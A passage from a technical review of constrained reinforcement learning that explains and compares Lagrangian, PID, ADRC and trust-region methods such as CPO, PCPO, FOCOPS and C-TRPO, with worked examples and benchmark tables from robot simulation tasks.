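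Raising K_I alone also shrank the oscillations and eventually removed them, even though the convergence proofs require the multiplier to change slowly. But it lowered the return because λ swung between extremes, so the policy learned almost entirely from reward in some rounds and almost entirely from cost in others. With a moderate K_I and a proportional term, λ stayed steadier and the policy could learn from reward in every round.

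When the scale of the reward changes, the right λ changes in proportion, and the PID gains have to change with it. To avoid retuning the gains, Stooke and colleagues rescaled the cost gradient to the same length as the reward gradient. Multiplying the rewards by 0.1 or 10 then made almost no difference to the learning curves.

### Active disturbance rejection

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* that PID gains are hard to tune and seldom transfer between tasks. They propose an alternative based on active disturbance rejection control (ADRC), an engineering method that estimates disturbances to a system and counteracts them.

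In the simplified model, the cost accelerates at a rate of f − λ. The disturbance f covers everything else that affects the cost, including policy updates that increase reward and measurement noise. A calculation called an observer estimates f from recent costs, and the program adds this estimate to λ to cancel f.

The method also replaces the budget with a moving target r, which starts at the policy's current cost and falls smoothly to d. If the cost starts level at 60, the budget is 25 and the tightening speed is 0.1 per round, the target is about 51 after 10 rounds and 26 after 50. This stops λ from shooting up at the start, when the policy is furthest from its budget. Writing e for J_C − r, the update is

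$$\lambda=(k_p+\omega k_d)\,e+(k_d+\omega)\,\dot e+\omega k_p\int e\,dt-\ddot r$$

with negative values set to zero. The constants k_p and k_d are gains, and ω controls how fast the observer adapts. The first three terms are a PID rule applied to e, and if ω is constant and r equals d throughout, the whole formula is a PID rule. ADRC's practical advantages are therefore the moving target and the automatic choice of ω, for which the program estimates a safe minimum from the measured costs as training proceeds.

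Zhang and colleagues report that ADRC cut the share of training trajectories over budget by up to 74%, the average size of the excess by up to 89% and the average cost by up to 67%. Those are the best cases. The table gives their PPO results on four driving tasks with a budget of 25, averaged over five runs:

| Task | Over budget: ordinary | PID | ADRC | Average cost: ordinary | PID | ADRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
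| CarButton | 90% | 85% | 50% | 84 | 69 | 34 |
| CarCircle | 47% | 53% | 21% | 34 | 31 | 19 |
| RacecarGoal | 81% | 72% | 47% | 54 | 49 | 30 |
| RacecarPush | 58% | 71% | 47% | 36 | 50 | 29 |

ADRC did best on all four, but on three of them its average cost during training was still above the budget. It reduced the share of trajectories over budget by 18% to 54% compared with the ordinary update. That share also varied widely between runs, with standard deviations of 13 to 25 percentage points.

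The PID controller did worse than the ordinary update on two tasks by the same measure, whereas the 2020 paper reported consistent improvements. One likely reason for the difference is that Zhang and colleagues used a library's default gains on every task, while Stooke and colleagues chose theirs by hand. That supports the complaint about tuning, but it also means that ADRC was not compared with a well-tuned PID controller. On RacecarGoal, removing either the moving target or the automatic ω raised PPO's share of trajectories over budget from 33% to more than 50%, compared with 79% for PID in the same test.

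ADRC was safer than PID partly because it left some of the allowed cost unused. When PPO trained Hopper, a one-legged jumping robot, under a speed limit, ADRC lowered the average cost from 24 to 17 compared with PID, but the average reward fell by 15%. With TRPO instead of PPO, ADRC halved the cost to 12 and reduced the reward by 25%. On a swimming robot, ADRC earned more reward than PID with TRPO but less with PPO.

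Zhang and colleagues also ran RCPO with and without ADRC, using three runs each. On HalfCheetah, ADRC reduced the share of training trajectories over budget from 18% to zero. The final policies had costs of 15 without ADRC and 10 with it, both within budget, but the policy trained with ADRC earned 28% less reward. The final policy from primal-dual optimisation (PDO), an older Lagrangian method, had a higher reward and a lower cost on HalfCheetah than any of the ADRC versions. ADRC did better on Hopper, where it lowered the cost of RCPO's final policy from 38, well over budget, to 9.

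ADRC's advantage is therefore clearest when violations during training matter in themselves. All these results come from the team that designed ADRC, whereas Spoor and colleagues compared the ordinary and PID updates, neither of which they had developed.

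## How does CPO build the safety budget into each update?

CPO calculates a new multiplier for every update, whereas PPO-Lagrangian builds its multiplier up over many rounds. CPO estimates how a small step would change the return, the cost and the policy's behaviour, then takes the step that gains the most return while keeping the estimated cost within the budget.

### Predicting the cost of a new policy

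CPO has to predict the cost of a policy that has not acted yet. It uses TRPO's surrogate objective with the cost advantage in place of the reward advantage:

$$L_C(\theta)=J_C(\pi_{\text{old}})+\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{old}}}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t\, r_t(\theta)\,A_C(s_t,a_t)\right]$$

This estimate ignores the fact that the new policy will reach different states. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, proved a limit on the resulting error:

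$$J_C(\pi_\theta)\le L_C(\theta)+\frac{2\gamma\,\epsilon_C}{(1-\gamma)^2}\;\mathbb{E}_s\big[D_{\mathrm{TV}}(\pi_\theta,\pi_{\text{old}})[s]\big]$$

D_TV is the total variation distance between the two policies' action probabilities, averaged over the states that the old policy visits. ε_C is the largest absolute value, across all states, of the new policy's average cost advantage. A matching bound limits how far the return can fall below its own surrogate.

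These bounds use an average over states rather than the worst state, so they also give a worst-case guarantee for the version of TRPO used in practice.

Training directly on the bounds would guarantee that the return never falls and the cost never exceeds the budget, but the steps would be tiny, so CPO uses a trust region as TRPO does:

$$\max_\theta\; L(\theta)\quad\text{subject to}\quad L_C(\theta)\le d,\qquad \bar D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{old}})\le\delta$$

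### Solving for the step

CPO solves this problem with TRPO's approximations, a straight line for the return and a quadratic for the KL divergence, and adds a straight line for the cost. Write x for the change in the parameters, g and b for the gradients of return and cost, and c for J_C(π_old) − d, the amount by which the current policy exceeds its budget (negative if it is within budget). The problem becomes

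$$\max_x\; g^{\top}x\quad\text{subject to}\quad c+b^{\top}x\le 0,\qquad \tfrac12 x^{\top}Hx\le\delta$$

where H is the Fisher information matrix from TRPO. If TRPO's step would stay within the budget, CPO takes that step. Otherwise the solution is

$$x=\frac{1}{\mu}H^{-1}(g-\lambda b),\qquad \lambda=\frac{g^{\top}H^{-1}b+\mu c}{b^{\top}H^{-1}b},\qquad \mu^2=\frac{g^{\top}H^{-1}g-\dfrac{(g^{\top}H^{-1}b)^2}{b^{\top}H^{-1}b}}{2\delta-\dfrac{c^2}{b^{\top}H^{-1}b}}$$

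Here λ is the multiplier for the cost constraint, as in PPO-Lagrangian, and μ is the multiplier for the KL limit, which sets the step length. (The original paper calls them ν and λ, respectively.) CPO needs only H⁻¹g and H⁻¹b, so it runs conjugate gradient twice per update, while TRPO runs it once.

Sometimes no step inside the trust region can bring the estimated cost down to the budget. CPO then ignores the reward and takes the step that reduces cost the most:

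$$x=-\sqrt{\frac{2\delta}{b^{\top}H^{-1}b}}\;H^{-1}b$$

As in TRPO, a backtracking line search then shortens the proposed step if necessary, but CPO checks the batch estimate of cost as well as the KL divergence.

### An example with two parameters

Suppose a policy has two parameters and H is the identity matrix. With δ = 0.005, the trust region is a circle of radius 0.1. The return's gradient is (30, 40), the cost's gradient is (0, 50), and the budget is 25. Only the second parameter affects cost, but increasing it also raises the return more than increasing the first does.

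| Current cost | Step | Predicted cost | Predicted change in return | λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | (0.06, 0.08) | 24 | +5.0 | 0 |
| 22 | (0.08, 0.06) | 25 | +4.8 | 0.35 |
| 27 | (0.092, −0.04) | 25 | +1.1 | 1.06 |
| 31 | (0, −0.1) | 26 | −4.0 | recovery step |

When the current cost is 20, CPO takes the same step as TRPO. When it is 22, TRPO's step would raise the cost to 26, so CPO stops the second parameter at 0.06 to stay within the cost limit. It uses the rest of the allowed distance on the first parameter and loses only 0.2 of the gain in return.

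When the policy starts at a cost of 27, it is already over budget, but CPO can bring the cost back to 25 and still improve the return. λ triples between these two rows without delay. When the policy starts at 31, the largest cost reduction within the circle is 5, which would still leave it over budget at 26, so CPO takes a recovery step and gives up 4 units of return.

### How much is the guarantee worth?

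The total variation distance is at most the square root of half the KL divergence (Pinsker's inequality). Combining this with the earlier bound gives a limit on the cost after an exact CPO update:

$$J_C(\pi_{\text{new}})\le d+\frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon_C}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, the factor multiplying ε_C is about 1,400. If the cost is at most 1 per step, no policy can have a discounted cost above 100. With a budget of 25, the bound is lower than this maximum only if ε_C is below 0.054. Achiam and colleagues used γ = 0.995 in their experiments, which raises the factor to about 5,600.

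Smaller updates shrink ε_C as well as the factor, because the old policy's average advantage is zero in every state. But ε_C depends on the worst state, while δ limits only the average divergence, so a large change in one rarely visited state can keep ε_C high.

The guarantee also applies to discounted cost. At γ = 0.995, an unsafe action at the end of a 1,000-step run counts for less than 1% of what it would at the start, so the guarantee is a poor match for a budget that counts every unsafe time step equally.

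### Why real updates exceed the budget

Even this loose bound is guaranteed only if CPO solves the local problem exactly, with the true advantages. In *First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space*, Zhang, Vuong and Ross (2020) list three sources of error in practice: the batch is a random sample, the straight lines and the quadratic are approximations, and the conjugate gradient method only approximates H⁻¹g and H⁻¹b.

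Sampling noise matters because CPO aims exactly at the budget whenever more reward would mean more cost. If its errors are as likely to be positive as negative, about half of those updates will exceed the budget. One of the original experiments used batches of 50 trajectories and a budget of 10. If costs varied between trajectories with a standard deviation of 10, the estimated average cost would have a standard error of 1.4.

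Errors in the cost advantages can be worse, because they can push every update in the same direction. Achiam and colleagues found that setting λ_GAE to 1 for cost made the estimated cost gradient much too large on their more complex robots, and CPO then took unsafe steps. The example above suggests why. If the current cost is 27 and CPO estimates the cost gradient as (0, 100) instead of (0, 50), it predicts that changing the second parameter by −0.02 will bring the cost down to 25, but the real cost falls only to 26. The researchers therefore used a λ_GAE of 0.5 for cost on these robots, and 0.95 for reward.

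The line search recalculates L_C at the proposed parameters, so it catches some errors from the straight-line approximation. It can't catch errors in the batch or the critic, because it reuses both.

Milosevic, Müller and Scherf (2025), in *Embedding Safety into RL*, report that CPO tends to oscillate around the budget and overshoot it. They attribute this to noisy cost advantages and to the budget having no influence until the policy is close to it. CPO can therefore overshoot even though it avoids the slow build-up of λ that causes overshoot in PPO-Lagrangian.

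Achiam and colleagues added a safety margin to compensate. A small network learned to predict the probability of entering an unsafe state within the next few steps, and they added this probability to the cost. CPO then kept the larger total within the budget.

### The original experiments

In the Circle task, a simulated robot earns reward for running around a large circle but must stay inside a narrow strip through its centre. The four-legged "ant", for example, had a circle of radius 10 and had to stay within 3 of the centre line. In the Gather task, the robot collects apples and avoids bombs. Achiam and colleagues trained a simple point robot and the ant on both tasks, and a humanoid on Circle only, with 5 or 10 runs each.

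"Constrained Policy Optimization" compared CPO with a Lagrangian method, primal-dual optimisation (PDO). Both used the same trust-region updates, so they differed mainly in how they set the Lagrange multiplier λ. Because of those updates, PDO is closer to a Lagrangian version of TRPO than to PPO-Lagrangian.

CPO kept the cost close to its budget in all five combinations of robot and task, and matched it almost exactly with the point robot. PDO usually met the budget by the end of training but often overshot or overcorrected on the way. With PDO, the ant stayed near its budget on Circle until about round 350, when it learned to run. It then needed a higher λ, but PDO could not raise λ fast enough, and the cost spiked. Starting λ at 1,000 kept the point robot within budget but sharply reduced its return in some cases.

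Most of these results are for the cost with the safety margin included. In a separate test without the margin, CPO's true cost slightly exceeded the budget, and adding the margin removed almost all of the excess.

The experiments are good evidence that a gradually adjusted λ can react too late, but weaker evidence that Lagrangian methods must react too late. Achiam and colleagues tried only two learning rates for λ, and the PID controllers described earlier had not yet been developed for this purpose.

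A test of fixed penalties on the ant's Circle task had a similar gap, as it covered only weights of 1, 5 and 50. A weight of 1 led to very high costs, while a weight of 5 stopped the ant from learning to earn any reward. A value between 1 and 5 might have worked.

### Projection: PCPO

*Projection-Based Constrained Policy Optimization* (Yang, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2020) introduces PCPO, which splits the update into two steps. PCPO first takes an ordinary TRPO step to increase reward. If the resulting policy would exceed the budget, PCPO then moves it to the nearest policy that meets a linear approximation of the cost limit.

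In the two-parameter example with a cost of 22, TRPO's step is (0.06, 0.08), and PCPO's projection reduces it to (0.06, 0.06). The predicted gain in return is 4.2, compared with 4.8 for CPO, because the projection shortens the step in the second parameter without lengthening it in the first.

PCPO does better when the policy is far over budget. From a cost of 31, its step is (0.06, −0.12), which brings the predicted cost down to 25 in one update and loses 3.0 of return. CPO's recovery step reached only 26 and lost 4.0. But PCPO's step is 0.13 long, outside the trust region of radius 0.1, where the estimates are less reliable. Accordingly, PCPO's worst-case bounds match CPO's when the old policy is within budget, but get worse the further it is over.

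Yang, Narasimhan and colleagues tested PCPO on Circle, Gather and two traffic-control tasks. They report that it averaged 3.5 times less constraint violation and about 15% more reward than earlier methods. However, Zhang, Vuong and Ross argue that those results do not show PCPO consistently beating CPO. Milosevic and colleagues describe PCPO as more stable than CPO but worse at maximising reward, which fits the example.

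### First-order methods: FOCOPS and CUP

FOCOPS, the method that Zhang, Vuong and Ross proposed, avoids H altogether. It first asks which policy would solve the local problem if the policy could be any set of action probabilities, rather than only those a particular network can produce. The answer has the form

$$\pi^*(a\mid s)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{old}}(a\mid s)\,e^{(A_R(s,a)-\lambda A_C(s,a))/\beta}$$

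The policy π* resembles the best RLHF policy for a given λ, but it starts from the latest policy rather than a frozen reference model, and uses advantages rather than scores. FOCOPS then trains the network towards π* with ordinary gradient steps. It skips states where the KL divergence from the old policy exceeds δ, and ends the round when the average divergence exceeds δ.

In theory, λ and β should both be calculated from the local problem, but this is impractical when there are many states and actions. FOCOPS fixes β and updates λ from the measured cost, much as PPO-Lagrangian does. It therefore loses the main difference between CPO and Lagrangian methods, which is that CPO calculates the multiplier afresh for each update.

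Zhang, Vuong and Ross trained six simulated robots under speed limits, with ten runs each. The table gives the average reward, with the average cost in brackets:

| Robot | Budget | CPO | PPO-Lagrangian | FOCOPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 103.1 | 1,406 (100.3) | 1,291 (98.8) | 1,830 (102.8) |
| HalfCheetah | 152.0 | 1,471 (150.1) | 1,141 (151.5) | 1,612 (152.4) |
| Hopper | 82.8 | 1,167 (80.4) | 1,434 (81.3) | 1,953 (81.8) |
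| Humanoid | 20.1 | 3,953 (15.8) | 471 (18.9) | 4,530 (18.6) |
| Swimmer | 24.5 | 20 (23.9) | 30 (24.7) | 32 (25.3) |
| Walker2d | 81.9 | 1,040 (78.1) | 2,074 (81.7) | 2,486 (81.3) |

FOCOPS earned the most reward on every robot in the table. CPO was the only method to keep its average cost within budget on all six, though FOCOPS and PPO-Lagrangian exceeded theirs only slightly. CPO also left more of its budget unused, most clearly on Humanoid. CPO earned more reward than PPO-Lagrangian on three robots and less on the other three.

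FOCOPS did not depend heavily on its settings. Values of β other than the best one, 1.5, reduced performance by 7.4% on average, and removing the cap on λ reduced it by only 0.3%.

*Constrained Update Projection Approach to Safe Policy Optimization* (Yang, Ji and colleagues, 2022) introduced CUP, which carries out PCPO's two steps, a reward update followed by a projection, with ordinary gradient methods. The paper also extended CPO's bound to cover advantages from generalised advantage estimation, which CPO and its successors had been using without a matching theory.

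*CSPO* (Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon, 2026) keeps PPO's clipping and a gradually adjusted λ, but uses the geometry of CPO to add an extra penalty whenever the policy is over budget. The penalty grows with the excess and shrinks where the cost changes steeply, since a small step is enough there. It acts like the proportional term of a PID controller whose gain adapts to the slope of the cost.

### A reshaped trust region: C-TRPO

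Milosevic and colleagues changed the trust region itself. Their method, C-TRPO, adds a second term to the KL divergence, so that a step uses up more of its allowance if it changes the cost. If the policy is m below its budget and a step would raise the estimated cost by a, the extra term is

$$a+(m-a)\log\left(1-\frac{a}{m}\right)$$

multiplied by a weight, which they set to 1. A rise of 1 adds 0.05 when the policy is 10 below its budget, and 0.31 when it is only 2 below. A rise larger than m is forbidden. The budget therefore affects updates well before the policy reaches it, and steers them along the boundary rather than straight at it. As the weight approaches zero, the update approaches CPO's.

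With exact costs and a safe starting policy, the idealised version of C-TRPO would never exceed its budget. The practical version relies on the same kind of noisy estimates as CPO, so it sometimes exceeds the budget. It then takes steps aimed only at reducing cost until the cost is below 80% of the budget, which keeps it from hovering at the boundary.

Milosevic and colleagues compared C-TRPO with nine other methods on eight Safety Gymnasium tasks, using five runs of 10 million steps each. Across the tasks, C-TRPO's returns were competitive with the best methods, and its final policies were within budget, unlike those of CPO and CUP. Its total cost above the budget, summed over all of training, was well below that of the other methods with high returns and similar to PCPO's. P3O, a penalty method, had an even lower total but earned less reward because it stayed far below the budget.

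Removing either the reshaped trust region or the 80% rule led to more violations. C-TRPO's advantage over CPO therefore comes from both a simple safety margin and the new geometry.

Other variants keep CPO's trust region but replace the limit on average cost. *TRC* (Kim and Oh, 2023) limits the average cost of the worst outcomes, and *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) accounts for how much the cost varies.

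### Could CPO train a language model?

The largest policy network in the original CPO experiments had about 9,000 parameters. For a language model with 7 billion parameters, H would have 49 billion billion entries. The conjugate gradient method avoids storing H, but *Stabilizing Policy Gradients for Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning in LLM Reasoning* (2025) calls even this method prohibitive for large language models. The method stores five vectors, each with one entry per parameter, and each iteration takes about as much computation as a backward pass, which computes a gradient.

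At four bytes per number, those five vectors would take 140 gigabytes for the 7-billion-parameter model. That is a lot of memory but feasible, since the Adam optimiser already keeps two such vectors. Computation is a bigger obstacle. If each of CPO's two conjugate gradient calculations took ten iterations, an update would need about 20 extra backward passes over the batch, whereas InstructGPT's training needed about one backward pass per batch. Estimating H from a fraction of the batch would reduce the computation but make the step less accurate.

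Noise in the cost estimates would be another problem. If 1% of a chatbot's responses are harmful, a batch of 512, the size used for InstructGPT, contains about five harmful ones. The standard error of the measured rate is 0.44 percentage points, almost half the rate. CPO calculates λ from the latest batch alone, whereas PPO-Lagrangian changes λ a little at a time and so averages the noise over many batches.

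CPO's guarantee doesn't apply directly to RLHF either, because RLHF normally sets γ to 1, which makes the worst-case bound infinite. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) derives new bounds for language models that are rewarded for a whole response. Applying the same reasoning to a cost would give a CPO-style limit for chatbots, though rare harm would still be difficult to measure.

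A trust region does not have to involve H. *TROLL* (2025) limits the KL divergence of each token's probabilities from those of the policy that generated the data. For the very few tokens that exceed the limit, the method finds the closest probabilities that meet it. This controls the size of an update, not harm, but it suggests that a constrained update for a chatbot would be more practical if it worked with token probabilities, as FOCOPS does with action probabilities.

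It is unclear whether anyone has used CPO's own update for RLHF. Some methods with similar names use direct alignment instead of solving CPO's local problem. SACPO, from *Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization* (2024), trains a model for one goal, such as helpfulness, and then for another, such as harmlessness. *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) adjusts a Lagrange multiplier by gradient descent.

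## Which methods keep to their budgets in robot simulations?

Most direct comparisons of PPO-Lagrangian with CPO use simulated robots. Almost every constrained method meets its budget when the only limit is on speed. Navigation among obstacles is harder, and CPO usually ends over budget. PPO-Lagrangian comes closer to meeting its budget there but often earns little reward.

### Safety Gym

Ray and colleagues built the 18 constrained tasks in Safety Gym by combining three robots, three jobs and two levels of difficulty. The robots are a simple point, a wheeled car and a four-legged machine called Doggo. The jobs are to travel to a series of goals, press a series of buttons, and push a box to a series of targets. Every trajectory starts with a new random layout, so a robot can't memorise a safe path. A trajectory lasts 1,000 steps, and the budget of 25 allows something unsafe in 2.5% of those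 steps.

Each algorithm had three training runs per task, of 10 million steps for the point and the car and 100 million for Doggo. Ray and colleagues divided each return by that of plain PPO, which ignores cost. They also measured how far the final cost exceeded the budget, relative to PPO:

$$\text{violation}=\frac{\max(0,\;J_C-25)}{J_C^{\text{PPO}}-25}$$

If PPO's cost on a task is 125, a cost of 75 scores 0.5, and a cost of 25 or less scores 0. Runs below the budget don't cancel out runs above it, so an algorithm whose cost hovers around 25 scores slightly above zero. The averages over all 18 tasks were:

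| Algorithm | Return | Violation | Cost over all of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| TRPO | 1.094 | 1.132 | 1.004 |
| CPO | 0.784 | 0.593 | 0.646 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.026 | 0.245 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.331 | 0.018 | 0.265 |

CPO earned more than twice the return of either Lagrangian method, but its excess over the budget was 59% as large as that of PPO, which was trained without a budget. Ray and colleagues rank every policy that breaks its budget below every policy that meets it, regardless of return, which is reasonable because a robot can easily earn more by ignoring the danger areas. CPO's return is only impressive if another method would have earned less at the same cost, and the table doesn't show that. The table also doesn't show what CPO would have earned with a stricter budget that brought its actual cost down to 25, since Ray and colleagues tried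 only one budget.

### Why did CPO do so much worse than in 2017?

In the original CPO experiments, CPO stayed close to its budget while a Lagrangian method often overshot. Ray and colleagues found the opposite. Bias against CPO is unlikely to explain their result, because Joshua Achiam co-wrote both papers.

Ray and colleagues attribute CPO's budget overruns to approximation errors in its updates, and infer that Safety Gym's tasks are harder than those in earlier tests of CPO. In the 2017 Circle task, the robot always had to stay inside the same strip, whereas a Safety Gym robot faces a new layout every time. Ray and colleagues also left out the safety margin used in 2017, a learned prediction of danger that CPO added to the cost. The missing margin probably explains only part of the difference from the 2017 results, since CPO without it exceeded its budget only slightly that year.

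Ray and colleagues tuned the settings by hand and warn that other settings might improve any of the algorithms. With only three runs per task, the difference in return between PPO-Lagrangian and TRPO-Lagrangian could also be partly due to chance. The difference in violation between CPO and the Lagrangian methods is much larger and appeared with every robot. CPO's violation scores were 0.35 with the point, 0.36 with the car and 1.07 with Doggo, while neither Lagrangian method scored above 0.06 with any of them.

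The Doggo results make the Lagrangian methods look better than they were. Doggo learned to walk and do its tasks under plain PPO, but its return was 0.0 under PPO-Lagrangian and 0.05 under TRPO-Lagrangian, so it met the budget because it achieved almost nothing. On the point and car tasks alone, PPO-Lagrangian's average return rises to 0.36, with a violation of 0.03. CPO did not solve Doggo's tasks either. It earned about half of PPO's return and went slightly further over budget.

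### Safety-Gymnasium and OmniSafe

Two later benchmarks used the same budget of 25 and added velocity tasks, in which a robot earns reward for moving forward but must respect a speed limit. *Safety-Gymnasium* reports results for 20 navigation and six velocity tasks, and OmniSafe's *On-Policy Algorithms* for eight and six. The table counts the tasks on which each method's average cost was within budget:

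| Method | Safety-Gymnasium: navigation (of 20) | Velocity (of 6) | OmniSafe: navigation (of 8) | Velocity (of 6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | 14 | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| PPO with a PID-controlled multiplier | 9 | 6 | 2 | 6 |
| CPO | 8 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| CUP | 11 | 6 | 1 | 6 |
| FOCOPS | 7 | 5 | 1 | 5 |

In the Safety-Gymnasium tests, the methods hardly differed on the velocity tasks, where each averaged between 54% and 61% of PPO's return. They differed more on the navigation tasks, which *Safety-Gymnasium* attributes to the randomness of those tasks. PPO-Lagrangian was within budget most often in navigation but averaged only 36% of PPO's return, while CPO averaged 67% and was over budget on most tasks.

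A selection of OmniSafe's results shows the size of the differences. Each cell gives the return, with the cost in brackets:

| Task | PPO | PPO-Lagrangian | CPO | FOCOPS | CUP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal | 25.4 (56) | 13.0 (26) | 20.5 (29) | 15.0 (34) | 14.4 (19) |
| CarGoal | 33.4 (58) | 13.3 (22) | 25.5 (43) | 15.2 (32) | 6.1 (36) |
| PointButton | 27.0 (152) | 4.6 (21) | 4.0 (40) | 5.9 (38) | 3.5 (40) |
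| CarButton | 17.5 (374) | 0.3 (56) | 0.8 (38) | 0.2 (32) | 1.5 (103) |
| Ant, speed limit | 5,978 (958) | 3,262 (12) | 3,099 (14) | 3,184 (15) | 3,216 (18) |
| Humanoid, speed limit | 9,116 (960) | 6,624 (6) | 6,465 (0.2) | 6,489 (14) | 6,110 (25) |

On CarButton, all four constrained methods gave up more than 90% of PPO's return and were still over budget.

PPO-Lagrangian's costs also varied more than CPO's. On PointGoal, for example, the standard deviation was 35 for PPO-Lagrangian and 8 for CPO. But plain PPO's costs also varied more than plain TRPO's on every navigation task, so the Lagrange multiplier may not be the cause.

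Ending each trajectory as soon as its cost reaches the limit was the only approach that met the budget on all 14 of OmniSafe's tasks, with either PPO or TRPO as the base. With PPO, it also earned more reward than PPO-Lagrangian on all eight navigation tasks. On five of those, however, the average cost was exactly 25 with no variation, which means that the robot kept doing unsafe things until the program stopped it. A robot in a real building may have no safe way to stop halfway through a task.

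Results also depend on the implementation. On four navigation tasks, *Safety-Gymnasium* compares its own SafePO library with other implementations of the same algorithms. CPO exceeded its budget on all four tasks in all three libraries tested, by 10% to 265%. PPO-Lagrangian stayed within budget on all four with OpenAI's original Safety Gym code, but on only two with SafePO. The evidence that CPO exceeds its budget on navigation tasks is therefore stronger than the evidence that PPO-Lagrangian stays within its budget. Returns also varied with the implementation. On the humanoid speed task, PPO-Lagrangian earned 72% of PPO's return with SafePO and 7% with OpenAI's code.

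### When no unsafe steps are allowed

The ranking of CPO and PPO-Lagrangian can reverse under a stricter limit. *SB-TRPO* (2025) tested hard constraints, which allow no unsafe steps. CPO was safer than PPO-Lagrangian on all seven navigation and velocity tasks, with 77% to 100% of its trajectories safe, compared with 45% to 86% for PPO-Lagrangian. But CPO's average reward was negative on five of the seven tasks.

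CPO's recovery step, which ignores the reward, is a likely reason. With a budget of zero, CPO may take that step in most rounds, so the robot learns to avoid danger but not to do its task.

### Fixed weights, gradient updates and PID updates

Testing at a single budget can make one method look best when another would do better at a different budget. Spoor and colleagues examined this with PPO on eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks, four in navigation and four with speed limits. They tested 25 fixed weights from 0.1 to 10, with ten random seeds per setting, for a total of 2,000 training runs. In another 480 runs, they compared three ways of setting the weight at two budgets per task.

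Plotting the average return against the average cost for each fixed weight gives an empirical *frontier*, which shows how much return PPO achieved at each level of cost. Its slope is the return gained per extra unit of cost. On the point robot's Circle task, the frontier is steep at low costs and nearly flat above about 20, so raising a budget of 50 would add almost no return. On the same robot's Button task, the slope is roughly constant. For Hopper, the one-legged jumper, the frontier is steep below a cost of 25, flatter up to about 300, and then steep again.

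Hopper's curve flattens and then steepens, so it can't show the best achievable return at every cost. A robot can mix two policies to reach any point on the straight line between them, and part of the curve falls below such a line. Either training missed better policies at intermediate costs, or noise and smoothing distorted the curve's shape.

The weight that matched a budget of 25 ranged from 0.73 on the Push task to 4.33 on the Button task. Spoor and colleagues rescaled the cost gradient to the length of the reward gradient throughout, so the different units of reward and cost don't explain this range. The right weight also changed with the budget. On Push, it rose from 0.73 to 2.24 when the budget fell from 25 to 10.

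They then compared the best fixed weight, read off these curves, with the ordinary gradient update of λ and with a PID update. The eight tasks and two budgets give 16 settings:

| How the weight is set | Average cost within budget | Highest return among those within budget |
|---|---|---|
| Best fixed weight | 9 of 16 | 2 |
| Gradient update | 12 of 16 | 7 |
| PID update | 9 of 16 | 6 |

In the remaining setting, PointGoal with a budget of 25, all three were over budget.

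The fixed weights did surprisingly badly, considering that Spoor and colleagues chose them from 250 training runs per task. On Circle with a budget of 25, the fixed weight gave a cost of only 4.8. On the four-legged Ant, it gave a cost of 506 when the budget was 400, and a return of −2,602 when the budget was 25, where both adaptive methods had returns above 3,300. The standard deviation of that negative return was 6,697, so a few disastrous runs probably pulled the average down. Spoor and colleagues attribute the smaller deviations from the frontier to smoothing. A fixed weight also can't respond when one run turns out more dangerous than the average run with the same weight.

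The gradient update went over budget in four settings, by at most 11%. The PID update missed by much more on PointGoal, where its cost was 27.5 against a budget of 10. This is probably because Spoor and colleagues set the proportional and integral gains to 0.0001 and used no derivative term. With those gains, λ barely reacts to the current cost and rises by only 0.001 per round when the cost is 10 over budget. λ started at 1, and the best fixed weight for that task and budget was 4.67. For λ to reach 4.67 within the 1,750 rounds of training, the cost would have had to average 21 over budget. It was still 17.5 over at the end, which suggests that λ had not finished rising.

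Spoor and colleagues acknowledge that they tried only one set of PID gains, so their result is weak evidence against PID control. It does show that a PID controller with unsuitable gains can do worse than the simpler update.

Neither update was always better, even within a single task. On Push, for example, the gradient update did best with a budget of 10 and the PID update with a budget of 25. Spoor and colleagues link this to the changing slope of the frontier. A method that stays well below its budget loses a lot of return where the frontier is steep, but little where it is flat. Some of the wins were also very narrow. On the two-legged Walker2d with a budget of 25, the gradient update had a return of 3,128 and the PID update 3,132, but the gradient update won because PID's cost was 29.8, which was over the budget.

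Spoor and colleagues recommend testing every method at several budgets. They also point out that individual runs can exceed a budget that the average run meets, and ask whether developers should train with a stricter budget than the one they need.

### CSPO

Belouadah and colleagues designed CSPO to bring a policy back within budget faster than PPO-Lagrangian does. If g is the amount by which the cost exceeds the budget and ∇g is its gradient, CSPO trains the policy with the multiplier

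$$\lambda_{\text{eff}}=\lambda+\alpha\,\frac{\max(0,g)}{\lVert\nabla g\rVert^2}$$

The second term is CSPO's extra penalty. The shortest parameter change that should remove the whole excess has length g/‖∇g‖, and α, between 0 and 1, sets the fraction of the excess to remove.

Suppose the cost is 10 over budget, α is 0.3 and the gradient has length 5. The extra term is 0.12, and with a step size of 1 it moves the parameters by 0.6, which should cut the cost by 3. If the gradient has length 10 instead, the extra term is 0.03 and the parameters move by 0.3, but the predicted cut is still 3. With the same gain in both cases, a PID controller's proportional term would make the second cut four times as large as the first and might overshoot. The extra term is zero when the cost is within budget, so it doesn't change which policies solve the original problem.

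Belouadah and colleagues compared CSPO with 11 other methods on five velocity and four navigation tasks, with a budget of 25 and five runs of 10 million steps each. The table shows some methods' returns on the navigation tasks, with costs in brackets. EPO is a penalty method that uses a separate network to adjust the penalty, and C-TRPO is the trust-region method that makes steps towards the budget harder.

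| Task | CSPO | PPO-Lagrangian | PID | CPO | C-TRPO | EPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal | 23.8 (23.7) | 21.8 (22.0) | 6.4 (25.1) | 22.6 (26.9) | 19.3 (24.8) | 20.2 (24.6) |
| PointButton | 10.2 (24.4) | 9.1 (24.1) | 1.4 (24.0) | 7.0 (25.0) | 6.5 (28.9) | 6.4 (24.3) |
| CarGoal | 27.1 (24.0) | 27.7 (26.8) | 6.2 (24.6) | 26.7 (27.4) | 23.1 (28.3) | 25.1 (25.2) |
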